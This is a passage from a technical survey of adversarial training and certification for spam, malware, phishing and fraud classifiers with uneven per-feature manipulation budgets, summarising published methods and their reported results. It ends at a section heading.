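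An artificial test shows more simply how preparing for deletions helps. Dekel and colleagues took 20 ordinary features and added two that always equalled the correct label, each assigned a value of 10. A support vector machine relied almost entirely on the two perfect features, and its error rose to 47.7% when both were missing. The classifier trained with N = 20 had an error of 22%, close to the best possible.

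A designer could replace the values with manipulation costs c_j and N with the adversary's budget B. But the linear program also requires a larger margin when more value remains undeleted, so the costs would affect the required margin as well as the attack.

The patent application *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Gai, Yang and Sahita, 2018) describes training a classifier to minimise its worst loss over sets of "compromiseable" features, which either a person or the system identifies. The designer can also limit the number of features that an adversary may compromise. Each feature is either compromiseable or not, so the scheme resembles a list of immutable features more than a graded rating. Much of the description concerns tainted training data, although the min-max loss would suit evasion too.

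### Preparing for too strong an attack

Deletion sets a feature to zero. In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) consider an adversary who can also change features partially, but only in malicious inputs. They train a support vector machine against two versions of this adversary.

In the *free-range* attack, she may move each feature by up to a fraction C_f of the distance to either end of its range:

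C_f(min_j − x_j) ≤ δ_j ≤ C_f(max_j − x_j)

If a feature runs from 0 to 10 and a spam message has a value of 8, setting C_f = 0.5 lets the spammer lower it by up to 4 or raise it by up to 1. The permitted change depends on the starting value, so the penalty is no longer the same for every malicious example.

The *restrained* attack moves each feature only towards a target, which in the experiments was the average legitimate input. If the target value is t_j, the adversary can cover at most this share of the gap:

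C_ξ·(1 − C_δ·|t_j − x_j|/(|x_j| + |t_j|))

Both constants lie between 0 and 1. A larger C_ξ makes the attack stronger, while a larger C_δ makes it weaker, especially when the gap between a feature's value and its target is wide. The reasoning is that a spam message that changes too much stops being useful to the spammer. If the target is 2, C_ξ is 1 and C_δ is 0.5, a feature that starts at 8 can cover 70% of the gap and reach 3.8. However, when x_j and t_j have opposite signs, the fraction inside the formula equals 1, so C_δ = 1 forbids any movement, even if the two values are close together. Subtracting the mean from each feature, as designers often do, could therefore change how far the adversary is allowed to move it.

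Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on a collection of 350,000 web pages, training on 2% of one half of it. In the test attack, they moved every malicious page a fixed share of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate page. The table gives accuracy for some of the settings.

| Training | No attack | Moved 30% | Moved 50% | Moved 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 87.4% | 76.9% | 64.4% | 53.4% |
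| Free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 81.4% | 79.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 68.4% | 64.9% | 61.7% | 65.8% |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 60.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.5 | 85.5% | 83.3% | 77.2% | 64.1% |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.9 | 82.2% | 80.3% | 74.9% | 67.1% |

Preparing for too strong an attack reduced accuracy. With C_f = 0.9, accuracy was 60.6% whatever the attack, as it would be if the classifier gave every page the same answer. The reason is easy to see at C_f = 1, where the adversary can move any malicious page to the lowest-scoring corner of the permitted range, and a linear classifier that flags this corner must also flag everything else in the range.

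The restrained version did much better. Zhou and colleagues write that it loses no accuracy when there is no attack, but on these web pages that is true only of the milder settings, and at C_ξ = 0.9 it lost about five percentage points. On a collection of emails whose two classes were easier to separate, even the free-range version with C_f = 0.5 lost only about one point without an attack (87.0% against 88.1%) and gained about nine when the spam moved halfway (83.6% against 74.2%).

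All these settings treat the features alike. Zhou and colleagues note that C_f, C_ξ and C_δ could have a separate value for each feature, since an adversary can often change some attributes and not others, but they didn't test this. Separate values seem like the natural way to fix the main fault of the free-range version, which is that it lets the adversary move every feature a long way. A designer could keep a large C_f for the wording of a page and a small one for the age of its domain.

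### Limits on each weight

Another approach leaves the hinge loss alone and limits the weights. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, apply it to Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. Drebin's features record whether particular strings appear in an app, such as a request for permission to send text messages or a call to a sensitive system function. If an attacker changes K of these yes/no features, the score can fall by at most K times the largest weight. Demontis and colleagues therefore train an ordinary support vector machine with the extra condition

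lower_j ≤ w_j ≤ upper_j

for every feature. After each training step, the algorithm moves any weight that has gone past a bound back to it. They call the result Sec-SVM.

Demontis and colleagues relate this to earlier work by Huan Xu and colleagues, who showed that the usual penalty on squared weights is equivalent to training against worst-case noise of limited Euclidean length. An ordinary support vector machine is therefore already trained against one kind of uniform budget, in which the attacker changes all the features slightly. If the attacker instead alters a few strings completely, the matching penalty is on the largest weight, which is the one-pot penalty from the table above with equal susceptibilities.

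The detectors were trained on 30,000 apps using 10,000 selected features, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless apps. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly fewer malicious apps than ordinary Drebin. When the attacker knew the weights, changing two features cut ordinary Drebin's detection rate to 60%, while it took fifteen changes to cut Sec-SVM's to the same level. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in ordinary Drebin and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

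This is a substantial gain for such a simple change. But as with the Flash detector, no choice of weights helps once an attacker changes enough features to make a malicious app look like a harmless one. Demontis and colleagues argue that it would be hard to make that many changes without breaking the app.

#### Even weights or weights on safe features

The formula has separate upper and lower bounds for each feature, a form Demontis and colleagues chose partly because some features are harder to manipulate than others. In the experiment, however, they used the same two bounds for all 10,000 features. The gain therefore came from spreading the weight more evenly, not from moving it to features that are hard to falsify.

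Spreading weight across features helps when they are about equally easy to falsify, but it can be wasteful when some are easier to falsify than others. Suppose a lender's classifier divides a total weight of 1 among stated income, years at the current address and late payments, all equally informative. An applicant with a budget of ε for each feature can change each of the first two by 2ε, but can't change the credit bureau's record of late payments. He can raise his score by about 1.33ε if the weights are equal, but can't raise it at all if all the weight is on late payments.

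If one feature carries all the weight, a mistake in the bureau's record or in the designer's rating would decide the case. Limits on the weights that depend on susceptibility offer a compromise. The one-pot penalty implies limits of the form |w_j| ≤ t/s_j, where t sets how strict they are overall. Features that are equally easy to falsify get equal limits, and those harder to falsify can carry more weight.

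Drebin would have been a good place to try this. Demontis and colleagues assumed that the attacker could add any feature but couldn't remove those in an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components. If a manifest feature has a positive weight, this attacker can't lower the score by changing it, so an upper bound on that weight restricts the classifier without making it more secure against this attacker. A detector that used only manifest features did significantly worse when there was no attack, so the other features were worth keeping. Looser upper bounds for the manifest features would have kept both kinds of feature.

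Demontis and colleagues suggest, as future work, giving higher weights to more robust features. But designers may still prefer to treat all features equally, they add, because it can be very difficult to tell which ones are harder to manipulate. This objection is reasonable for 10,000 strings from Android apps, but weaker for the few dozen fields on a loan application.

### Letting the adversary respond

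The methods so far assume that the adversary wants whatever hurts the designer most. In *bilevel* training, the adversary has her own objective. The designer chooses the weights first, anticipating that the adversary will then pick the disguise that best serves her objective against those weights. If several disguises are equally good for the adversary, *pessimistic* bilevel training assumes that she uses the one that is worst for the designer.

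Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, add a limit on how far the simulated adversary can change her data. Their example is a spam message warning that the reader's account "has been compromised". A linear filter flagged this message but passed a version that said the account was in danger. A string of random letters suited the simulated spammer even better. Without a limit, training would therefore prepare the filter for gibberish that a real spammer would gain nothing by sending.

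The filter receives each message as a list of numbers from BERT, a language model that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. Benfield and colleagues require the original and disguised messages to have a *cosine similarity* above a threshold. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two lists and equals 1 when they point the same way. A threshold of 0.9 would allow the reworded message, which scored 0.992, but not the gibberish, which scored 0.735. The simulated spammer can still multiply the whole list by any positive number, because that doesn't change the angle.

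They trained on the earliest 2,000 of 68,338 emails and tested on later years, then did the same with fake and genuine reviews of mobile phones. Their classifier did better than ordinary logistic regression in every test year on both collections. But they report results from the best settings for each year, which an operator couldn't have known in advance. The comparison between settings is more informative, and it shows that giving the simulated adversary too much freedom made the classifier worse, as with the free-range attack. Across 100 random starting points, the loosest threshold they tried on the constrained model (0.9) consistently gave the worst median performance, and a threshold of 0.999 gave much steadier results than no limit.

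The spammer's separate objective matters less here than the name "bilevel" suggests. For each message, the spammer's gain and the designer's loss depend only on the score, and lowering it helps the spammer and hurts the designer. The spammer's best disguise is therefore also the designer's worst case, so this is the usual min-max problem with a different limit on the changes. A bilevel model would differ more from min-max if the spammer's objective also penalized her changes. A model by Brückner and Scheffer includes such a penalty, though their solution method restricts how they can measure distance.

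This limit also applies to the message as a whole. The individual numbers BERT produces have no clear meaning, so nobody could say how easily a spammer can falsify each one. For a table of named features, a designer could replace the cosine limit with the weighted squared budget.

### Why taking turns can fail

When there is no formula for the worst attack, designers commonly alternate between attacking the current classifier and retraining it. Balcan and colleagues prove that this process can fail to converge, even for a linear classifier.

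They call a feature *non-robust* if |μ_j| ≤ ε, which means the adversary can move its average to zero or past it. Suppose μ_j = 0.01 and ε = 0.02. If the current classifier has a positive weight on the feature, the adversary shifts it by 0.02 against the correct label, and its average becomes −0.01. The next classifier is trained only on the shifted data, so it gives the feature a negative weight. The adversary then shifts the original data the other way, raising the average to 0.03, and the weight turns positive again. With enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, a substantial part of the total weight keeps changing sign.

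The game does have a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own. The adversary shifts each non-robust feature just enough to bring its average to zero, which makes it useless for prediction. The designer gives it zero weight, so the adversary gains nothing by moving it further. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which ignores all the non-robust features. Designers can also reach a classifier that ignores them by minimising the worst-case formula directly instead of taking turns.

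Balcan and colleagues compared the two procedures on artificial data with one robust feature, which was right 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak non-robust ones. Taking turns gave 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack, while minimising the formula gave 70% on both. On images of the digits 0 and 1, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was about 20% when taking turns and 80% when minimising the formula.

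The failure depends on how thoroughly the designer retrains. In the digit test, the two procedures did about equally well when each round made only one small adjustment to the weights, but taking turns did worse when each round made two or more. Each round also discarded the earlier attacks. Li and Vorobeychik, and Tong and colleagues, instead added new falsified examples to the old ones, so the proof doesn't apply to their procedures.

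Balcan and colleagues use a uniform budget, but the result about the formula carries over to uneven ones, where a feature is non-robust if |μ_j| ≤ εs_j. The argument is short. Like them, assume that the features are independent of one another within each class and that their averages in the two classes are μ_j and −μ_j. Take one example and let A be the part of its worst-case loss, before the cut-off at zero, that doesn't involve feature j. Averaged over the possible values of feature j, the loss is at least

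max(0, A − w_jμ_j + εs_j|w_j|)

because the average of a convex function is never less than its value at the average. If |μ_j| ≤ εs_j, this is at least max(0, A), which is the loss with w_j = 0. Dropping the feature therefore never raises the average worst-case loss, and it lowers the penalty on squared weights, so the best classifier gives the feature no weight.

Independence is a strong assumption for real tables. The average wage in an applicant's district may not predict fraud by itself, in which case its μ_j is zero and the test would reject it. But it can help a lender judge whether a stated income is plausible, and a classifier trained on the worst-case formula could rightly give it some weight if it is hard enough to falsify. The designer should therefore let training set such weights rather than use the test to delete features beforehand.

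## Training neural networks and tree ensembles with uneven budgets

A neural network has no simple formula for the worst permitted attack, because the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others. Designers therefore search for a harmful change to each training example, usually by *projected gradient descent*. They start with δ = 0 and repeat three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest.
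2. Move δ a short way in that direction.
3. If δ has left the permitted set, replace it with the nearest point in the set. This step is the *projection*.

After perhaps 20 rounds of attack, training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the falsified input x + δ, and the attack then starts again on the adjusted network. If the limit on total squared change treats all features equally, the permitted changes form a ball of radius ε. When δ falls outside the ball, shrinking it to length ε gives the nearest permitted change.

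Erdemir and colleagues change the limit to ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where Ω is a matrix. If Ω is diagonal, an adversary who changes only feature j can move it by up to ε/Ω_jj, so a larger entry means a smaller budget. Setting Ω_jj = 1/s_j gives the weighted squared budget used earlier for linear classifiers. With suitable off-diagonal entries, ‖Ωδ‖ is the Mahalanobis distance described earlier.

### A shortcut that weakens the simulated attack

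With two features, the new limit changes the permitted region from a circle to an ellipse, so shrinking δ no longer gives the nearest permitted point. Erdemir and colleagues' formula still shrinks δ, multiplying it by ε/‖Ωδ‖ whenever ‖Ωδ‖ exceeds ε. The result is always a permitted change, but it may be far from the most harmful one because shrinking δ doesn't change its direction.

Suppose the loss is linear with gradient (3, 4), Ω = diag(0.5, 2) and ε = 2. The adversary can move feature 1 alone by up to 4, or feature 2 alone by up to 1. Taking a long step along the gradient and scaling it down to fit the budget gives δ ≈ (0.74, 0.98), which raises the loss by about 6.1. The best permitted change, δ ≈ (3.79, 0.32), raises it by about 12.6. The scaled step achieves about half the possible increase because it moves the hard feature further than the easy one. Taking more steps doesn't help,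 because the gradient is the same everywhere.

For a linear loss with gradient g, the shortcut raises the loss by ε‖g‖²/‖Ωg‖, while the best permitted change raises it by ε‖Ω⁻¹g‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the shortcut never raises the loss by more than the best change does. With a diagonal Ω, the two increases are equal only when all the features that affect the loss have the same budget.

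The gap could mislead training. If a network depends only on feature 1 and its gradient is (3, 0), the shortcut finds the best attack, δ = (4, 0), which raises the loss by 12. If the network then comes to depend on feature 2 as well, so that the gradient becomes (3, 4), the true worst case rises slightly to 12.6, but the simulated damage falls to 6.1. During training, this would look like a large gain in robustness. A real network's gradient changes during the search, so the search may move towards a better attack, but the shrinking step does not help it do so.

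Searching over u = Ωδ instead of δ fixes this. The permitted set for u is a ball, so shrinking is correct again. The gradient with respect to u is Ω⁻¹g, here (6, 2), and shrinking a step in that direction to length 2 gives u ≈ (1.90, 0.63). Dividing u by the entries of Ω gives the best δ.

An immutable feature would need an infinite entry in Ω, so it is easier to set its part of the gradient to zero at every step, which is called *masking*. Masking does no harm if all the remaining features have equal budgets. Erdemir and colleagues write their mask as a matrix with zeros for the immutable features. A designer should not use that matrix as Ω in ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, because a zero entry there would let the feature change without limit.

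### Malware, credit and spam

Erdemir and colleagues trained networks with uniform and uneven budgets on four datasets. They falsified 90% of the malicious examples and none of the others, to preserve accuracy on unaltered examples. For each comparison, they chose ε so that the average length of δ was about the same under every method.

The Windows malware data had 2,381 features and 600,000 labelled training files. The test used 9,000 real malware files padded with constant filler, text from a harmless file such as a licence agreement, or bytes chosen to lower another detector's score. The mask confined the simulated changes to the three groups of features that such padding affects. The table shows the share of padded files that each network caught, comparing the mask with uniform training and with a budget computed from the covariance of harmless files.

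| Average length of δ | Uniform | Covariance | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| 6.7 | 86.3% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| 11 | 89.3% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
| 18 | 90.2% | 90.7% | 94.8% |
| 25 | 88.4% | 89.0% | 95.8% |

Standard training caught 73%. The defences slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered files, from 96.6% with standard training to between 95% and 96.3% at these sizes.

With each method at its best size, the covariance budget beats the uniform one by less than a point (90.9% against 90.2%), while the mask beats it by more than five. Knowing which features the attacker could change therefore helped much more than knowing how the features vary. But the comparison favoured the mask, because it came from knowledge of the attacks used in the test and because the shortcut doesn't weaken it as it can weaken the covariance version. The mask also did not help against every attack.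 At an average length of 6.7, the masked network missed about 71 of every 1,000 files padded with harmless text, and the uniform one missed 59.

The PDF malware test described earlier also used a covariance budget. In that test, uneven training caught 92.9% of the falsified files and uniform training caught 87.4%.

The German credit results are too close to support a strong conclusion. The network with standard training caught 60% of the 155 falsified applications in the test. At the largest training size, the uniform network caught 70.6% and the best uneven one 71.3%, a difference of about one application. The widest gap at any size was 2.6 points, or four applications. No network was more than 70% accurate on unaltered applications, and approving everyone would be right about 70% of the time, since 700 of the 1,000 applicants in the data are good risks.

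In tests on Twitter spam, one attack built a simple local model of the detector and used it to falsify accounts. A detector with standard training caught only 17.5% of these accounts. With an average length of 0.7, detectors trained with uniform budgets caught 89.6%, and those trained with uneven budgets caught 89.1% to 90.7%. When the average length was 1, the rate fell to 87.3% with uniform budgets but rose to 91.4% to 93.3% with uneven ones.

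On the Twitter data, the uneven networks also did better against uniform attacks, which are what uniform training prepares for. After training with changes averaging 0.3 in length, the uniform network caught 30.5% of the inputs falsified with a limit of 0.5, and the covariance network caught 61.8%. A more realistic model of the adversary can't easily explain this difference, which suggests that the gains have more than one source. One possible reason for the difference is that the shortcut changes some examples more than others, so an average of 0.3 includes some much larger changes.

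All these detection rates fairly measure the networks as trained, because the test attacks did not use the shortcut. They don't show how well a network would do after training against the full uneven budget.

### Budgets in money

Kireev and colleagues give the adversary a budget of ε dollars per input and set a price for each change. For home-loan applications, they price a new SIM card at $10, a temporary transfer of a car's ownership at $100 and a forged diploma at $1,000. They also price the external credit score, which an applicant can raise by paying someone with good credit to share an account. They assume each deal costs $10,000 and halves the gap between the score and its maximum of 1, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95. If the designer replaces the score x with log₂(1 − x), every unit of change costs $10,000, and the designer can treat the score in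 training like any other feature with a constant price.

A fixed budget treats a $5,000 loan and a $500,000 loan alike, although a fraudster would spend far more to get the second. Kireev and colleagues therefore also model an adversary who attacks only if the gain exceeds the cost by at least τ dollars. For an application worth g(x), she will spend up to

ε(x) = max(0, g(x) − τ)

With τ = 0, the classifier has to withstand $5,000 of changes to the small application and $500,000 of changes to the large one. With τ = $400,000, it has to withstand $100,000 of changes to the large application and none to the small one. Raising τ therefore concentrates protection on the inputs that could cost the lender most.

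Exact attacks on such data require a search through combinations of values, which can take seconds per input. Training needs thousands of attacks, so Kireev and colleagues replace the set of affordable inputs with a larger set that is easier to search. A numerical feature gets one price per unit for increases and another for decreases. A categorical feature becomes a list of entries with a 1 for the current value and 0 elsewhere, and the cost of changing it is

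(cheapest price of any switch) × (total change in the entries)/2

Switching from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) changes the entries by 2 in total, so it costs the full price. The simulated adversary can also make half a switch for half the price. An existing algorithm finds the nearest point in a set of this shape. Kireev and colleagues adapt it to prices that depend on direction, so they don't need the shrinking shortcut.

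The larger set contains every affordable input, but also many impossible ones. For example, a change of device type is priced at $0.10. With a $10 budget, the formula allows the device entries to change by a total of 200, while a real switch changes them by 2. The limited step length in training keeps the total to 20, which is still ten times too large. The formula also uses the price of the cheapest switch for every switch, even when the new value is harder to get.

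The method was tested with TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, on about 600,000 card transactions and 300,000 home-loan applications. Before any defence, the attacks worked on nearly every card transaction that TabNet had classified correctly, with an average profit of $125. After TabNet was trained against a fixed budget, an adversary with the same kind of budget made substantial profits only by spending more than the designer had assumed. But training TabNet against a $30 budget on card transactions reduced accuracy so much that blanking out the three changeable features worked better.

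Training with budgets that depend on the gain also protected against the intended adversary. On card transactions, the adversary could succeed only by accepting less profit than the τ used in training. On home loans, training with τ = $1 million cut the adversary's success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy. Networks trained this way also resisted an adversary with a fixed budget better than undefended networks.

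Protection against an adversary with a fixed budget carried over less well to one who weighs gain against cost. On home loans, it did little to stop her, and some versions raised her measured profit. That measure is the average profit per *successful* attack, so it can rise when her total profit falls. If she could make $10,000 on one loan and $500,000 on another, blocking the first would raise her average from $255,000 to $500,000. Still, a defence that stops mainly small frauds does little for the lender, who should look at the total loss as well as the average.

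### Categories with different prices

Some values of a categorical feature are much harder to get than others. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) reports that Yahoo email addresses were on sale for $0.12, while an Earthlink address required an internet subscription, estimated at $50. Some providers no longer accept new customers, so a fraudster is unlikely to have one of their addresses, and having one remains good evidence that a customer is honest.

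They give each feature a table of prices for switching from any value to any other, with an infinite price for impossible switches. They also require a feature's entries to be zero or more and add up to 1, so the simulated adversary can't raise an entry to 20, though she can still send an input that is 70% Yahoo and 30% Earthlink. The search alternates between projecting onto the set of valid mixtures and projecting onto the set of points within budget, until it finds a point in both.

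The new method gave higher accuracy than the money-based method above in every comparison, with and without an attack. On card transactions, accuracy fell steeply as the assumed budget rose towards $1, where most email addresses become affordable. It then stayed level until the budget was large enough for the more expensive ones.

#### Passing robustness from a network to trees

Designers often prefer decision trees to neural networks for data in tables, but a tree's output jumps at each split and gives no useful gradient. Kireev and colleagues therefore use a neural network to prepare the data for the trees. Its first layer turns each category into an *embedding*, a short list of numbers. They alternate between fitting the rest of the network on unaltered data and adjusting the embeddings on falsified data. Two categories should therefore end up with similar embeddings if the adversary can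 easily switch between them and would otherwise benefit from doing so.

A tree can split between two numbers however close they are, so closeness alone doesn't protect it. The last step therefore merges embeddings that are closer than some threshold into their average. An ordinary tree algorithm then trains on the merged values. These resemble the combined features that Li and Vorobeychik used for synonyms, except that the groups are learned during training.

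The table gives accuracy without and with an attack. The adversary's budget per input was $10 for card fraud, $1 for bank-account fraud and $100 for a simulated set of card purchases. *Boosted trees* are built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

| Data and classifier | Ordinary: no attack | Ordinary: attack | Robust embeddings: no attack | Robust embeddings: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
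| Card fraud, random forest | 83.6% | 48.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Card fraud, boosted trees | 81.2% | 53.9% | 79.3% | 78.5% |
| Bank accounts, random forest | 72.3% | 42.8% | 65.8% | 65.8% |
| Bank accounts, boosted trees | 74.1% | 49.2% | 68.1% | 67.5% |
| Card purchases, boosted trees | 83.1% | 69.9% | 79.6% | 72.5% |

On card fraud, the defence made a very large gain under attack and lost two or three points on unaltered data. For comparison, a forest trained by an earlier robust method with a uniform limit reached 69.0% both with and without the attack. The defence helped much less on card purchases, where the ordinary trees were already fairly resistant. There it gained 2.6 points under attack and lost 3.5 without one.

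Both random forests with identical scores in the two columns were apparently unaffected by any change within the adversary's budget. Merging had probably removed the distinctions she could exploit. A forest trained without the changeable features would also be unaffected, but it would lose the distinctions between values that are easy to falsify and values that are hard to falsify. The main results don't include such a forest, so they don't show how much accuracy merging saves by keeping those distinctions.

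### Building the ratings into each split

A designer can also use the ratings while growing the trees. An ordinary algorithm builds a tree from the top down. At each point it tries many splits, such as "domain age below two years", and keeps the one that best separates the classes. Chen and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps the split that best separates the classes after the worst permitted attack.

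Suppose four phishing sites have wording scores of 6, 6.5, 7 and 9, and four legitimate ones have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A split at 5 separates them perfectly. But if a phisher can lower the score by 3, the first three phishing sites can cross the threshold, so the split gets three of the eight sites wrong. Even the best split on wording would get two wrong under this attack. Suppose also that the phishing sites have domain ages of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 3 years, while the legitimate ones are 2.5, 5, 6 and 8 years old. The best split on age, at two years, gets one site wrong. If the phisher can add at most one year, no other phishing site can cross, so the split still gets only one wrong under attack. An ordinary algorithm would therefore split on wording, while the robust one would split on domain age.

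The examples that could cross a threshold form its *uncertain set*. With 30 uncertain examples, there are about a billion ways to divide them between the two sides, and the algorithm may have to consider thousands of thresholds. Chen and colleagues therefore take the uncertain examples in turn and put each on whichever side makes the split worse. This may miss the worst division, but it found a more damaging one than the best earlier method in 93% of cases on average. It also works with any of the usual measures of split quality, so they could add it to standard software for random forests and boosted trees.

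Even with a uniform budget, the new algorithm made evasion harder. On four standard datasets, the smallest change needed to fool its boosted trees was on average 2.78 times as large as with ordinary training and 1.25 times as large as with the earlier robust method. For random forests, the ratios were 3.52 and 1.7.

They then used the ratings for Twitter spam links described earlier. The best of the 19 versions raised the attacker's total cost of evasion to 10.6 times that of ordinary training. It also had higher accuracy, fewer false alarms and a higher cost of evasion than the earlier method with a uniform budget. The two methods differ in both the algorithm and the shape of the budget, so the improvement can't be attributed to the ratings alone. The attack used to measure cost followed the same kind of ratings as the training, so the 10.6 figure depends on those ratings being right.

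Allowing larger changes during training generally reduced accuracy but didn't always make the classifier harder to evade. This is another reason to try several limits rather than assume the largest are safest.

Chen and colleagues give every feature a separate limit. Kireev and colleagues object that such limits can't represent the total cost of an attack, since an adversary with $100 can't spend $100 on every feature. Separate limits are safe if each is at least as large as what the whole budget could buy, but the classifier may then lose accuracy by resisting combinations of changes that the adversary couldn't afford. Separate limits do let the algorithm evaluate each split on its own, without tracking what the adversary has already spent elsewhere in the tree.

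### Features computed from other features

Many fraud detectors use features that the adversary never enters, such as the number of payments on a card in the last 24 hours, which the detector computes from past records. If a simulated adversary directly raises this count from 5 to 12, the resulting input may be impossible, because the seven extra payments would also change other features.

In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023), Melo, Bravo and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, let the adversary change only the raw data and then update the features computed from it. They call this *attack propagation*. Some updates are simple arithmetic. If a card has spent $1,200 in the last hour, including a current payment of $100, cutting that payment to $50 makes the total $1,150. The update is harder when the adversary moves a payment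 to another time, because different past payments then fall within each time window. Recomputing everything would be slow, so they estimate the new values with lookup tables and regression models, and drop the features that these estimate badly.

They interviewed fraud experts to set a cost for each kind of change, on a scale where making every change to the maximum costs 100:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
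| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of payment | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

These costs apply to actions, and one action can change many features. For example, a new card number resets every count and total for the card. Melo and colleagues call the exact values illustrative.

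The data included about 34 million online transactions from a payment network, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. The detector used boosted trees and about 250 computed features. Each round of the chosen version of training replaced 5% of the fraudulent training examples with falsified versions and added more trees. Melo and colleagues measured performance by how much fraud the detector caught at false-alarm rates of up to 1%.

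Moderate attacks reduced the ordinary detector's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones made it no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but reduced performance on unaltered transactions by 4% to 7%, with the largest loss after training on the most aggressive attacks. Training with a limit of 30, which rules out changing cards, gave better protection against small attacks than training with higher limits.

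The test attacks made the same kinds of changes as the training attacks, with the same difficulty assigned to each, so a fraudster using a method not included in training might do better. Still, with propagation, a detector with many computed features isn't trained to withstand records that could never occur, and its designer has to rate only a handful of actions instead of 250 features.

### An Android detector with restricted changes

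*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) used a simple uneven budget to train an Android malware detector. The detector won the track for attacks on features in a competition held by the 2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. It starts from nearly 1.5 million yes/no features of the same kind as Drebin's.

During training, the attack flips up to 100 features per app, choosing the ones that raise the loss fastest among changes that wouldn't break the app. For example, an attacker can safely add a permission that the app never uses but can't remove one that it needs. Every allowed change counts the same toward the budget, however hard it is to make. To save time, training reuses each batch of apps up to ten times, improving the attack and the network together.

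DeepTrust first runs a network trained against strong attacks. If that network's score is too low to flag the app as malicious, DeepTrust runs a second network, trained against weaker attacks, along with a detector of unusual inputs. If these don't produce a decision, it applies a lower threshold to the first network's score. The table shows the share of malicious apps each detector caught as the attacker changed more features. Sec-SVM is the linear classifier with bounded weights described earlier.

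| Detector | False alarms | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.4% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.4% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Second network alone | 0.4% | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| First network alone | 1.7% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| DeepTrust | 1.0% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |

DeepTrust clearly did best against 50 and 100 changes, though it missed four out of five malicious apps in the hardest test. It is less clear how much adversarial training contributed. The second network did about as well as Sec-SVM, a much simpler model, at the same rate of false alarms. The first network did far better, but it raised nearly four times as many false alarms and exceeded the competition's limit of 1%.

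When the attacker instead modified real app files without knowing the detector's features, DeepTrust caught 77.7% of them, compared with 11.7% for Sec-SVM and 35.8% for the best of the other entries. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues varied the number of simulated changes, how training picked them and how many times it reused each batch. They didn't compare training with and without the restriction to safe changes, so it's unknown how much the uneven budget itself helped.

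## Proving that no permitted falsification succeeds

Even if one attack on a classifier fails, another might succeed. A *certificate* is a proof that no falsification within a stated budget changes the classifier's answer on a given input. For a linear classifier, the proof takes one subtraction. In the earlier three-classifier example, C gave the malicious input a score of 2.5 and the adversary could lower it by at most 1.3, so no permitted change gets that input past C.

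A certificate doesn't show that the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a classifier can certify an input that someone has already falsified. If a phisher gets his site well over the boundary between phishing and legitimate, the filter may certify it as legitimate, because only a large change would get it flagged again. A filter that labels every site legitimate can certify every input, but it catches no phishing. The useful figure is therefore the share of malicious test inputs that the classifier both flags and certifies. Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker who sees them, because she can skip the changes they rule out.

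### Boxes with a different width for each feature

A neural network computes its answer in many simple steps. Starting with a range for each feature, a designer can work out a range that must contain each intermediate value and, finally, each class's score. If the score range for the current answer lies entirely above the range for every other class, no change within the starting ranges can alter the answer. The calculated ranges can be too wide. For example, if two intermediate values are always equal and both run from 1 to 3, this method gives their difference a range of −2 to 2, although it is always 0. Every input the method certifies is therefore safe, but it may fail to certify some safe inputs.

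The starting ranges form a box around the input, and their widths can differ between features. If the adversary can move each feature j by up to εs_j, the designer can use those widths directly. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, instead search for the largest-volume box they can certify. They adjust all the widths by gradient steps, then shrink the box slightly until the proof holds.

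On three image datasets, the geometric mean width of these boxes was 1.05 to 3.3 times that of the best uniform box for ordinary networks, and 1.5 to 5.2 times for adversarially trained ones. For a given network, the boxes around different images had nearly the same proportions. The widths therefore mostly reflect which features the network is insensitive to and may not match what an adversary can change.

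Classifier B from the earlier example has weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and gives the malicious input a score of 3.5. The largest box allows changes of about 1.17 to feature 1 and 3.5 to feature 2. The real adversary can change them by 2 and 0.2, which is outside this box, yet B withstands her with 0.4 points to spare. To certify that B is safe, the designer should fix the proportions of the box at 2 to 0.2 and search only for its overall size. B remains safe until the adversary's budget grows to about 1.13 times its current size. The largest box is still useful for finding weak spots, which are features where the box is narrow and susceptibility is high.

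### A linear program for a chosen budget

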